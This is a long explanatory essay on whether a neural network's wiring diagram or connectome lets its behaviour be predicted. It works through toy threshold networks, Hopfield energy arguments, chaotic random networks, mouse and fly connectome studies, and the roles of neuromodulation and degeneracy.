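# Whether knowing a neural network's connectivity allows prediction of its behaviour

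## What counts as knowing a network's connectivity, and as predicting its behaviour?

A neural network is a set of units that influence one another through connections. In an animal, the units are neurons, cells that pass signals to each other mostly across small junctions called synapses. In an artificial network, the units are simple computing elements in a program, and the connections are stored as numbers. Biologists can now map nearly every synapse in the nervous systems of a few small animals, and engineers have always been able to read every connection in the networks they build. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how far knowing a network's connections makes it possible to predict its behaviour.

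Sebastian Seung, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and J. Anthony Movshon of New York University publicly debated the question "does the brain's wiring make us who we are?" at Columbia University on 2 April 2012 (Radiolab, *The Great Brain Mapping Debate*, 2012). Seung had a new book out in favour of connectomes, maps of all the connections between a brain's neurons. According to Hutton's recap, *Brain Brawl*, Seung held that tracing these connections is the best route to understanding perception, memory, and disorders such as schizophrenia that might come from faulty wiring. Movshon replied that seeing every connection would not show how the connections give rise to a perception or a memory. He added that molecular switches inside synapses may help to maintain memories, and that a map of connections would miss them.

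Movshon's example was the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302-neuron connectome had been available since 1986. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* quotes him as saying, "That connectome by itself has not explained anything." Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the worm for decades and was in the audience, disagreed, saying that worm researchers start from the wiring diagram whenever they form a hypothesis. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012) reports that Seung responded that the worm's neurons are technically hard to record from, and that the science writer Carl Zimmer, one of the moderators, answered that this should not matter if Seung's hypothesis were true. Zimmer had a point, because if wiring were enough to predict activity, researchers would need recordings only to check their predictions.

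Movshon and Bargmann did not really contradict each other, though. Movshon wanted a comprehensive model of how the worm produces its behaviour, while Bargmann was defending a tool for choosing experiments. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the argument has continued in much the same terms, even with a complete fly connectome available. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "connectivity" and "prediction" to mean different things, and a very small network is enough to distinguish these meanings.

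### One equation and three units

The simplest models of a neural network come down to a single update rule:

x_i(t+1) = f( Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + b_i )

Here x_i(t) is the activity of unit i at time t, and the network's state is the activity of all its units. W_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. A positive weight excites the receiving unit, a negative weight inhibits it, and a weight of zero means there is no connection. The bias b_i sets how easily unit i becomes active. The function f turns the total into the unit's next activity. The network's dynamics are this rule and the activity that results from applying it repeatedly.

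In the oldest version, from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943, f is a threshold and a unit is either on or off. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) writes the two values as +1 and −1 and shows that a change of variable turns them into 1 and 0. Much of the arithmetic in current artificial networks has the same form, with a smoother f.

For example, a network might have three on/off units. Unit 3 excites unit 1 with weight +1 and inhibits unit 2 with weight −3. Unit 1 excites unit 2 with weight +2, and unit 2 excites unit 3 with weight +1. Every bias is −0.5, and a unit switches on if its total input plus bias is above zero. If units 1 and 3 are on and unit 2 is off, the state is (1, 0, 1), and one step goes as follows.

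| Unit | Weighted inputs plus bias | Total | Next activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1 × 1) − 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (2 × 1) + (−3 × 1) − 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (1 × 0) − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The new state is (1, 0, 0). Applying the rule repeatedly gives (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and then (1, 0, 0) again, so a single pulse of activity circles through the units forever. This repeating pattern is an attractor, a state or cycle of states that a network settles into and does not leave by itself. The network's only other attractor is complete silence, since (0, 0, 0) leads only to itself. The other seven possible starting states all end in the circling pulse.

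A network's behaviour also depends on the order in which its units update. In the example, all units update at once. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews a model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982, in which one randomly chosen unit updates at a time. If the example's units updated this way, the circling pulse could stop. For instance, if unit 1 updates first from the state (1, 0, 0), it receives no excitation and switches off, and all units stay off from then on.

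### How much of the structure is known

The most basic knowledge of a network's connectivity is its wiring diagram, a list of which units connect to which. In the three-unit network, unit 3 connects to units 1 and 2, unit 1 connects to unit 2, and unit 2 connects to unit 3. This list does not determine the network's behaviour. If the connection from unit 3 to unit 2 changed from −3 to +3, the list would stay the same, but every starting state except silence would end with all three units permanently on. Someone with only the diagram could not tell whether the network would produce a circling pulse or get stuck at full activity.

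A richer description adds the sign and strength of each connection, but it still leaves out how each unit responds to its input. Lowering the bias of unit 1 from −0.5 to −1.5 while keeping the original weights prevents that unit from ever switching on, and the network then falls silent from every starting state.

Only a complete specification determines what a network does next. It includes the weights, the biases, the response function, the order of updating, the starting state and any outside input. An artificial network's parameter file comes close to this, but its numbers cannot be interpreted without the code that applies them. The file, the code, the input and the seed for any random numbers the program draws together determine the output.

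A connectome falls well short of that. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005), in *The Human Connectome*, introduced the word for a matrix with a 1 wherever anatomists have confirmed a connection and a 0 wherever they have confirmed that there is none. Further entries would then describe each connection, including its strength, sign and conduction delay. They proposed to begin with regions of the human brain, because they thought a map of its estimated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections was infeasible for the near future and perhaps unnecessary. Vogelstein (2011), in *Q&A*, recounts that Patric Hagmann independently coined the same word in 2005, also for maps made with magnetic resonance imaging. Other researchers soon argued that it should refer to connections between neurons. For worms and flies, it now means a measured wiring diagram of the nervous system, usually with a count of the synapses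 between each pair of cells.

A connectome is more than a list of connections, because synapse counts are some guide to strength, but it is less than a full table of weights, because it usually lacks each connection's sign (whether it excites or inhibits). The fly connectome is a matrix of about 139,000 rows and columns, mostly zeros, and according to The Transmitter the data do not include the signs. They also omit electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from cell to cell. Modellers have to add such details or assume them. One group took the signs from software that predicts which chemical transmitter each neuron releases. The neurons' response properties are even harder to obtain. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, start from the fact that biologists can measure the connectivity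 of every neuron in a circuit but not the dynamics of each one. Bargmann and Marder's *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) adds that connectomes also lack neuromodulation, the chemical signals that change how neurons and synapses respond without changing the wiring.

How much these gaps matter depends on how much the units differ. NeuroDojo gives the eye of the horseshoe crab as a favourable case. It has one type of photoreceptor, so the cells are nearly interchangeable and differ mostly in their connections. Haldan Keffer Hartline worked out the circuit and showed how neighbouring receptors sharpen the contrast at edges by inhibiting each other. Robert Barlow and colleagues later built a realistic model of the whole retina on this basis. Even there, the explanation needed the sign of the connections as well as their layout. Few circuits are so uniform. The fly's medulla, a single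 part of its visual system, has at least 100 types of cell.

Neuroscientists also use "connectivity" to mean the statistical association between the activities of two brain parts, or the causal influence of one part on another. Colombo and Weinberger (2017), in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*, distinguish these two from each other and from physical connections. Researchers infer association and influence by measuring activity, or by disturbing the network and observing what follows, so anyone who uses those measurements to predict behaviour is not predicting from structure alone.

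### What there is to predict

The least ambitious prediction is of a network's output for a single input. Someone with the complete specification can make it by running the rule, as in the table above. This happens whenever someone uses an artificial network.

Predicting long-run behaviour means finding the attractor where the activity ends up, rather than a single next state. Running the three units for four steps from (1, 0, 1) is enough to see the cycle close, but one run reveals only one attractor, and a network may have many. *Effect of dilution in asymmetric recurrent neural networks* (2018) set out to map all the attractors of networks of on/off units, which meant exploring every possible starting state. The study updated all units simultaneously, partly to make the simulations faster.

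Other predictions are claims about all inputs, for example that no starting state except silence ever leads to silence. For the three-unit network eight runs settle the matter. In general a single counterexample refutes a claim of this kind, while any number of successful runs short of the full set leaves it open. Sometimes a proof does the work instead. In Hopfield's network the weight from one unit to another equals the weight in the other direction. Writing J_ij for the weights and letting each unit be +1 or −1, one can define an energy for every state:

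E = −½ Σ_ij x_i J_ij x_j

Yampolskaya and Mehta show that updating a single unit never raises the network's energy. Since the network has only finitely many states, it cannot keep lowering its energy forever, so it must come to rest from any starting state. This can be proved without simulation, but the proof does not show where the network will rest. Hopfield chose the weights so that certain stored patterns would be resting states, but the network can also stop in unintended mixtures of them. The proof also requires the weights between each pair of units to be equal in both directions. The three-unit network does not meet this condition, and it cycles forever.

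Finally, predicting behaviour can mean predicting the effect of a change to the network itself, such as destroying a neuron or deleting a connection. If the inhibitory connection from unit 3 to unit 2 is deleted, a pulse started from (1, 0, 0) still circles exactly as before. Starting from (1, 0, 1), however, the altered network settles into a cycle with two units on at every step, where the original had one. An observer who had recorded only the single pulse could not have told the two networks apart. Sourmpis and colleagues make the same point at a larger scale in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They built two reference networks with different connectivity and similar observable activity, fitted models to them, and tested whether the models could predict the effects of disturbances not used in the fitting, which a model may fail to do even if it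 reproduces the recorded activity.

Bargmann defended the worm's connectome on the grounds that the diagram suggests which cells are worth disturbing, which is a weak form of this last kind of prediction. In his complaint, Movshon asked for much more, including an explanation. Whether a correct prediction amounts to an explanation is a separate question.

### Determined, but not necessarily cheap to compute

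A network's specification determines a behaviour if it allows only one outcome. (In a brain, where some of the activity is random, the specification may fix only the probabilities.) Even when the outcome is determined, finding it may take a long time. The update rule gives the next state, so finding the state after a million steps may require applying the rule a million times. Some networks have a regularity that allows a shortcut. The circling pulse, for example, repeats every three steps. A million divided by three leaves a remainder of one, so a network that starts at (1, 0, 0) will be at (0, 1, 0) after a million steps. A larger network may have no such regularity.

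Missing information and limited computing power are separate problems. More computing cannot recover whether an unmeasured connection is +3 or −3, and a better microscope will not shorten a calculation. There are three possible obstacles to prediction. First, each unit added to a network of on/off units doubles the number of possible states, so claims about all of them may be impossible to check. Second, a measured wiring diagram omits much of what governs the network's activity. Third, even with a complete specification, some questions may need more computation than anyone can supply.

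## Does the number of possible states make prediction hopeless?

If each of the worm's 302 neurons could only be on or off, its nervous system would have 2^302 possible states, or about 8 × 10^90. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, by the usual estimate. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35 of them, a negligible fraction.

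The number of possible wirings is far larger. Each neuron could connect to any of the 301 others, so there are 90,902 possible connections. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2^90,902 wiring diagrams, a number with over 27,000 digits, even without counting differences in sign or strength. Artificial networks have the same problem. A language model, a network that produces text, takes in a prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

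Knowing the worm's wiring diagram rules out all other wirings but does not reduce the number of possible states. Suppose an observer can only watch the network, without knowing the rule that turns one state into the next. For three on/off units, the observer has to fill in a table with eight rows, one for each state, showing which state follows. There are 8^8, or nearly 17 million, ways to fill it in, and after seven rows are known, the eighth entry could still be any of the eight states. With 302 units, any feasible amount of watching leaves almost the whole table blank, so the observer cannot rule out that some unseen state leads to a seizure. Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, claim that the human brain's size, with 86 billion neurons and over 100 trillion connections, makes microscopic modelling computationally intractable, but they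 do not prove it.

A network's weights and biases, however, fix every row of its table. In the three-unit network, nine weights and three biases fix all eight rows. For 302 units, 90,902 weights and 302 biases fix all 8 × 10^90 rows, and anyone who has these numbers can compute any row in a single step. The counting argument therefore rules out listing every case, but not predicting a particular one or proving something about all of them. Ramaswamy (2018), in *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits*, is pessimistic about understanding brains because of a proof about one particular kind of question, not because of the number of states. He warns that a combinatorial explosion "does not necessarily imply algorithmic intractability".

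Sampling also works well in huge state spaces. Running a network from 10,000 randomly chosen states is enough to estimate the share that end in silence to within about one percentage point, whether the network has 30 units or 302. But sampling will miss rare exceptions. If one state in a billion led to a seizure, 10,000 trials would almost certainly not find one, even though the 302-unit network would have 8 × 10^81 such states. The sample also has to resemble the cases that matter. Almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so they are a poor guide to a language model's behaviour on prompts that people write.

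### A large space with a short rule

A 64-bit adder, the part of a computer that adds two 64-digit binary numbers, has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. People are sure what an adder will do even though nobody could test every pair.

An adder can be a network of the on/off units described earlier. It adds column by column from the right, as children learn to do. Each column has three inputs, a digit from each number and the carry from the previous column. One unit computes the next carry from these inputs, with a weight of +1 on each and a bias of −1.5. A second unit computes the column's digit of the sum. It receives the same three inputs with weight +1 each and the carry unit's output with weight −2, and has a bias of −0.5.

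| Inputs that are on | Carry unit's total | Carry | Sum unit's total | Digit of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

These four rows cover everything that can happen in a column. If every column is correct whenever the carry into it is correct, and the first column has no carry coming in, then all 64 columns are correct for all 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. If all units update at once and the inputs stay fixed, the right answer appears within 65 steps.

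A table with 2^20 entries, about a million, each filled in by tossing a coin, would be far smaller than the adder's table. But nobody could predict an entry without looking it up, because knowing the other entries wouldn't help.

One objection is that engineers designed the adder to be understood, with identical columns that interact only through the carry. Evolution and training need not produce networks that are as easy to understand. The more interesting cases are therefore networks that nobody designed unit by unit, but whose weights have some overall property that a theorist can use.

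### Weights that force a network to settle

Hopfield's memory network is the classic example. Its energy, E = −½ Σ_ij x_i J_ij x_j, never rises if the weights are symmetric (equal in both directions) and no unit connects to itself. The total input to a unit k is h_k = Σ_j J_kj x_j. Unit k appears in the energy once as a sender and once as a receiver. Because the weights are symmetric, these two contributions are equal and sum to −x_k h_k. The update rule gives x_k the same sign as h_k. If the signs already agree, nothing changes. Otherwise the unit flips, its contribution goes from +|h_k| to −|h_k|, and the energy falls by 2|h_k|.

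The same argument limits how long the network can take to settle. Suppose a network of 30 units stores five patterns, and the weight between two units is the number of patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they disagree. There are 435 pairs of units, and each contributes at most 5 to the energy in either direction, so the energy lies between −2,175 and +2,175. Every weight is a whole number, so each flip lowers the energy by at least 2. The network therefore settles after at most 2,175 flips, although it has over a billion states.

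Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, ran networks of this size from random starting states to see where they settled. Storing a pattern also stores its mirror image, with every unit reversed, so there were ten intended resting states. About 85% of runs ended in one of them, 10% in stable states of no obvious meaning, and the rest very near an intended one. If the starting state differed from the nearest stored pattern in five units or fewer, the network reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. So one can usually guess the outcome by comparing the starting state with the stored patterns, without running the network.

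Hopfield found that recall becomes poor when a network stores more than about 0.15 patterns per unit. Yampolskaya and Mehta explain this limit by splitting each unit's input into a signal from the pattern being recalled and interference from all the others. If the signal has size 1, the interference from P patterns in N units has a typical size of √(P/N). As P grows, the interference eventually flips too many units for accurate recall.

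When Hopfield kept only the sign of each weight in a network of 100 units, the network made about as many errors with nine stored patterns as it did with twelve using the full weights. Someone with a map of which connections excite and which inhibit could have predicted most of what this network does without knowing the exact weights. This is encouraging for connectomics, but it depends on the network being built to store patterns as Hopfield's was.

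Connections between real neurons are not generally symmetric, and without symmetry the proof fails. A flip still lowers one half of unit k's contribution to the energy, but the other half can rise or fall. Hopfield also simulated asymmetric networks of 30 units, with random weights chosen independently in each direction. In one such network, all 50 runs ended in one of two or three states. Occasionally a network fell into a simple cycle, and sometimes it wandered irregularly within a small region of about 25 states, out of a possible billion. But 30 units is a small network, and his simulations of 100 units were too slow for him to measure much.

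### Chaos, and what remains predictable

Large asymmetric networks can behave much less tamely. The standard model is one that Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers published in 1988, and Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, give its full derivation. Its units vary smoothly instead of switching on and off. In one common form, the rule is

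dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij φ(x_j)

where x_i is the unit's internal level, φ(x_i) is its activity, and φ is an S-shaped function such as tanh, which is close to a straight line for small inputs and flattens out at ±1. The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N, so g sets their overall scale.

The behaviour of a very large network depends on whether g is above or below 1. The term −x_i makes activity decay, while the connections feed some patterns of activity back onto themselves with a strength of up to about g. If g is below 1, the decay is stronger than this feedback and all activity dies out. If g is above 1, some patterns grow until φ flattens out and limits their growth, and the network then fluctuates irregularly forever without outside input.

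These fluctuations are chaotic, which means that two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. An initial error δ grows roughly as δe^(λt), where λ is the network's largest Lyapunov exponent. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ, the forecast stays useful for a time of about

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about 6.9/λ, and another thousandfold improvement adds as much again. Knowing every weight exactly does not remove this limit. The limit matters most for brains, where any measurement of the state has some error. In an artificial network, one can copy the state exactly and rerun the same arithmetic, and the copy will behave as the original does, however chaotic the network is.

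Averages are a different matter. Each unit's input is the sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so in a large network it behaves like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Theorists can then replace the whole network with a single typical unit driven by noise η:

dx/dt = −x + η(t), where ⟨η(t)η(t+τ)⟩ = g² ⟨φ(x(t))φ(x(t+τ))⟩

The angle brackets denote averages. The second equation requires the noise to have the same statistics as the activity it produces, because in the real network the noise is the activity of the other units. Solving the two equations together gives the typical size of the fluctuations and how quickly they become uncorrelated with their past values. The equations contain no individual weights, so two large networks with the same g but different random weights have the same averages, up to differences that shrink as 1/√N.

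*Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) points out that fully describing the dynamics of an on/off network without an energy function requires the master equation, which tracks the probability of each of the 2^N states. Averaging over the random weights makes it possible to work with a few typical quantities instead.

The wiring statistics are not quite enough by themselves, though, because networks with the same random weights can become chaotic in quite different ways, depending on how their units respond. With tanh, λ rises gradually from zero as the network becomes chaotic. Pazó (2024) replaced tanh with other S-shaped functions and found that if φ steepens on either side of zero, chaos appears suddenly, with λ already well above zero.

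### How many directions the activity takes

Even chaotic activity does not spread through the whole space of possible states. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2023) calculated the dimension of the attractor in such networks and found it much smaller than the number of units.

Structure in the wiring can confine activity further. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) added a simple structured component to random weights. This component takes one pattern of activity as input and outputs another, m. When the structured component was strong enough, the network's activity lined up along m. When the random and structured parts were comparable in strength, the activity could be chaotic while its average still pointed along m. A theorist who knew m could thus predict the direction of the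 average activity but not the fluctuations around it.

Connectomes contain far more than one such component. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a theory for networks with many, in work since published in Physical Review X. They build the weight matrix as

J = Σ_a D_a ℓ_a r_aᵀ

where component a responds to the activity pattern r_a, produces the pattern ℓ_a, and has strength D_a. They then ask how many dimensions the resulting activity fills, which they measure by the participation ratio:

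PR = (Σ_k λ_k)² / (N Σ_k λ_k²)

Here λ_k is the variance of the activity along its k-th independent direction (not the Lyapunov exponent). If 1,000 neurons varied equally along 50 directions and not at all along the others, the ratio would be 0.05.

With randomly chosen patterns, the dimension of activity depends on just two numbers, even though the network has millions of weights. One is the overall coupling strength, which plays the role of g. The other is the effective rank, roughly the number of components strong enough to matter, as a fraction of the number of neurons. Simulations of 5,000 neurons agreed closely with the formula. Just above the onset of chaos, an effective rank of R multiplies the dimension by 1/(1 + 1/R), compared with a network without structure. An effective rank of 0.25 therefore cuts the dimension to a fifth.

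This difference appears only in how neurons vary together, so recordings of single neurons would not reveal it. In the model, the fluctuations of individual units depend only on the coupling strength, so they can be the same in two networks with very different effective ranks.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a real brain. Clark and colleagues analysed the connections among 18,028 neurons in the fly's central brain. The participation ratio of the squared component strengths (the singular values of the weight matrix) was 0.18, compared with 0.5 for independent random weights, so the fly's wiring is concentrated in relatively few strong components. But the patterns these components respond to overlap strongly with the patterns they produce, and the two-number result assumes that they do not. Once the theory includes such overlaps, the dimension depends on the full joint distribution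 of strengths and overlaps, which is a much longer statistical summary, though still not a list of every weight. Clark and colleagues also did not compare their predictions with recordings of fly activity. Knowing the dimension is of little help in predicting what a network does, since two networks could fill the same number of dimensions while driving completely different behaviour.

### A compressed map of mouse cortex

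A more direct test is to compress a real connectome and see how well the result predicts recorded activity. Zhang, Zhang and Mihalas did this with data from mouse visual cortex in *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces*, a 2025 preprint. The data come from the MICrONS Consortium's *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). The consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons while an awake mouse watched natural and artificial stimuli, then used electron microscopy to reconstruct the same tissue, which contained more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

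The method first uses multidimensional scaling to place each neuron in a low-dimensional space, so that neurons with similar anatomy are close together. A simple linear model, trained on the recordings, then reconstructs activity from these positions. The compressed connectome accounted for 68% of the variance in activity similarity, compared with 56% for similarly simple models that used the full connectome.

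Compression most likely improved the prediction by removing detail that a simple model cannot use and would otherwise fit by accident. The compressed map comes from the full connectome and contains no information that the original lacks, so a more flexible model with the full connectome might do as well or better. The result shows that a useful part of the wiring fits into a few dimensions, but not that the discarded detail has no effect on the neurons.

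The 68% also refers to how similar the activities of different neurons are, not to the activity itself. Playing the recording backwards would leave the correlation between every pair of neurons unchanged, so a perfect prediction of those correlations would not tell us the order of events. Predicting similarity from wiring is also less surprising than predicting activity, because neurons in visual cortex that respond alike tend to connect to each other. The consortium's paper reports that this holds across cortical layers and visual areas. Finally, the model needed recordings for training, all of which came from one mouse. The result is evidence that wiring and activity share a structure, which is weaker than predicting activity from wiring alone.

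Zhang and colleagues describe this shared structure as hyperbolic. In a hyperbolic space, the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of twigs on a tree grows with each level of branching, so it suits hierarchies better than flat space does. The worm's neural activity may have a similar structure that the usual methods mostly miss. In *A framework for analyzing global Caenorhabditis elegans neural activity*, the three best flat dimensions captured only about 37% of the variance in the recorded activity, and the researchers turned to a hyperbolic map as a possible improvement.

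Each of these successes depended on a regularity in the network, not on a small number of possible states. The adder has identical columns, Hopfield's network has symmetric weights, and the random networks have so many independent connections that individual ones average out. Someone had to find each regularity and show that it applied. A real nervous system may have regularities that nobody has found, and for some questions there are proofs that no general shortcut exists, but the number of states doesn't indicate whether either is the case.

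## Can one wiring diagram produce different behaviours?

Two units that inhibit each other show that it can. Suppose each unit receives a constant outside drive of 1 and inhibits the other with strength w (a weight of −w). Their activities, x and y, follow

dx/dt = −x + max(0, 1 − wy)

dy/dt = −y + max(0, 1 − wx)

The term −x makes activity decay, and the max stops a unit's input from pushing its activity below zero. Theorists call networks with this response "threshold-linear".

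If w is 0.5, setting both rates of change to zero gives x = 1 − 0.5y and y = 1 − 0.5x, so both units settle at 0.67, whatever the starting state. If w is 2, the unit that starts with more activity settles at 1 and the other at zero, because the active unit sends an inhibition of 2, which more than cancels the other's drive of 1. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, since each unit connects to the other.

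### Where the behaviour changes

Equal activity is a resting state at every value of w, with both units at 1/(1 + w). At w = 2 that would be one third each. What changes is whether the network returns there after a small disturbance. Let u be the difference x − y. While both units are active, subtracting one equation from the other gives

du/dt = (w − 1)u, so u(t) = u(0) e^((w−1)t)

Decay shrinks the difference between the two units' activities at rate 1, and mutual inhibition amplifies it at rate w. The units therefore become equal if w is below 1, and any difference grows if w is above 1. At w = 2, a lead of 0.01 grows to about 0.2 in three units of time, and the weaker unit falls silent soon afterwards. The state with a single winner also becomes possible at w = 1, because a winner with activity 1 inhibits the other unit by w, which must be at least 1 to cancel that unit's drive.

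Real connections are rarely equal in both directions. *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks* (Geneson, 2025) solves the general case, where unit 2 inhibits unit 1 with strength a and unit 1 inhibits unit 2 with strength d. Small disturbances to the shared state grow or shrink at rates −1 ± √(ad), so the state can be stable only if ad is below 1. With equal drives, a and d must also both be below 1, or one unit's activity would have to be negative. If a is 0.5 and d is 1.5, unit 1 wins from every starting state. The same two-connection diagram can therefore produce stable sharing, a winner that depends on the starting state, or a winner that is always the same unit.

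How much uncertainty about w matters depends on how close w is to the value at which the behaviour changes. Suppose a synapse count gives the strength to within a factor of two. If the true value is 3, the estimate lies between 1.5 and 6, and the network produces a single winner at every value in that range. If the true value is 1.2, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4, which includes values on both sides of the change, so the prediction could be wrong.

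### What a connectome leaves out

The two-unit diagram omits the signs of the connections as well as their strengths. The same diagram also fits connections that excite rather than inhibit, and the signs change the outcome as much as the strengths do.

| Connections | Strength 0.5 | Strength 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each unit inhibits the other | Both settle at 0.67 | One unit at 1, the other silent |
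| Each unit excites the other | Both settle at 2 | Activity grows without limit |
| Unit 1 excites unit 2, which inhibits unit 1 | Unit 1 at 0.4, unit 2 at 1.2 | Unit 1 silent, unit 2 at 1 |

In larger networks, the signs of the connections can determine whether activity settles. Zang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Structural constraints on the emergence of oscillations in multi-population neural networks*, proved a rule for threshold-linear units that form a single ring. A disturbance travelling round the ring changes sign at each inhibitory unit. It comes back reversed if the number of inhibitory units is odd, which can keep the activity oscillating, but if the number is even it comes back with its original sign and the ring settles. Oscillation also needs strong connections. Three inhibitory units with equal drives and equal connection strength w settle if w is below 2. Above 2 they have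 no stable resting state, so their activity keeps changing. Replacing one of them with an excitatory unit, and giving the unit it excites no outside drive, removes the oscillation at any connection strength.

This rule can be useful to someone who knows the signs of the connections but not their strengths. Zang and colleagues applied it to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain where persistent oscillations accompany the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Researchers traditionally attributed these oscillations to a loop between two of the structures, the subthalamic nucleus and the external globus pallidus. But in recent experiments, silencing the globus pallidus almost completely stopped the oscillations, while silencing the subthalamic nucleus did not. Zang and colleagues found at least six loops through the cortex and basal ganglia whose signs allow oscillation, and the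 globus pallidus belongs to five of them. This fits the experiments, but their results were already known. The analysis also treats whole populations of neurons as units, and their signs are simpler to determine than those of thousands of individual cells.

How the units respond to input matters just as much. If each of the two inhibitory units multiplies its input by a gain g, the switch from sharing to a single winner happens at gw = 1 instead of w = 1. With a connection strength of 0.8, the units share activity if the gain is 1, but one silences the other if the gain is 1.5, so even a perfect table of weights would not be enough to predict the behaviour. Real neurons differ in more than gain, and some fire in rhythmic bursts without any input.

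Electrical synapses have the opposite effect because they let current flow from the more active cell to the less active one. This adds c(y − x) to the first equation and c(x − y) to the second, where c is the strength of the coupling. The difference between the units now grows at rate w − 1 − 2c, so the switch happens at w = 1 + 2c. With w = 2 and c = 0.6, both units settle at one third, whereas someone whose map showed only the chemical synapses would have predicted that one unit wins.

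Synapses also change with use, but a connectome shows them at only one moment. Suppose that at w = 2 the winner's inhibition of the other unit gradually weakens while the winner is active. Once it drops below 1, the silent unit becomes active. That unit's own inhibition is still 2, so it silences the first. If the weakened synapses recover while their unit is silent, the two units can keep alternating instead of settling into a steady state.

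The assumptions modellers make in place of these details affect the simulated activity. According to the review *Connectomes*, errors in the predicted signs carry over into the simulation, and the relation between synapse count and weight is probably not linear. Modellers also often treat each neuron as a single point, which ignores how its branches combine their inputs. The resulting model copies the wiring but runs it under assumed dynamics in a single state, so it does not replicate the living brain.

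### A known circuit with several rhythms

A real brain shifts between states, largely because of neuromodulation. The best-studied example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces the fast pyloric rhythm, which helps to filter food, and the slower gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth inside the stomach. Neuroscientists worked out its connections decades ago, mostly by recording from pairs of neurons, which also showed them whether the connections were excitatory or inhibitory.

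In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder used this circuit to examine what a wiring diagram leaves out. Different neuromodulators make the same ganglion produce different versions of its rhythms, and some neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other. Cutting the nerve that supplies neuromodulators often slows or stops the pyloric rhythm, although every connection within the ganglion remains. In the two-unit network, a chemical that lowers w from 2 to 0.5 lets both units stay active instead of one silencing the other, without adding or removing a connection.

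Bargmann and Marder also stressed that one neuron can often influence another by several parallel routes, some excitatory and others inhibitory. The wiring diagram includes all of these routes but doesn't show which one dominates at a given moment.

They still consider the ganglion's wiring diagram useful, because it shows which neurons can affect each other directly and rules out many explanations of a rhythm, but it is not enough to single out one rhythm. A supporter of connectomics could reply that neuromodulation has a structure of its own, which biologists can also map. Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, did this for the movements a fly makes when it sheds its old cuticle during metamorphosis. Hormones released one after another govern the sequence of movements. By identifying the neurons that respond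 to each hormone, Diao and colleagues found that these neurons form a layered hierarchy, which the synaptic wiring alone had not revealed. For the worm, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of signalling outside synapses. Such maps show which neurons a chemical can reach. Predicting what the network will do now also requires knowing how much of each chemical is present, which varies from moment to moment.

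### Many settings, one rhythm

Different settings of one circuit can produce nearly the same behaviour, so an observer cannot always work backwards from the behaviour to the settings. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range that biologists had measured in real animals. Some of these had nearly indistinguishable activity despite very different synapses and cells.

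Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. The study counts against prediction in both directions. Although all the versions shared the same circuit layout, 98% failed to produce a realistic pyloric rhythm, and knowing that a version's rhythm was realistic was not enough to identify its settings.

Degeneracy becomes a problem for prediction when something changes, because versions of a network that behaved alike before the change can behave differently after it. For example, one pair of mutually inhibiting units, A, has a connection strength w of 0.5 and an outside drive of 0.75, while another, B, has a strength of 0.9 and a drive of 0.95. Each unit settles at drive/(1 + w), which is 0.5 in both pairs, so a recording of the settled activity cannot distinguish them. If every connection is then strengthened by 0.3, both units in pair A stay active at 0.42, but w in pair B rises above 1 and one unit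 silences the other.

Many engineered circuits for walking robots switch gaits by changing their connections. In *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on single neurons to argue that this is unreliable when the neurons are degenerate. Neurons with very different ion channels (the pores that carry current across the membrane) may fire in the same way in isolation but respond quite differently to the same change in the network.

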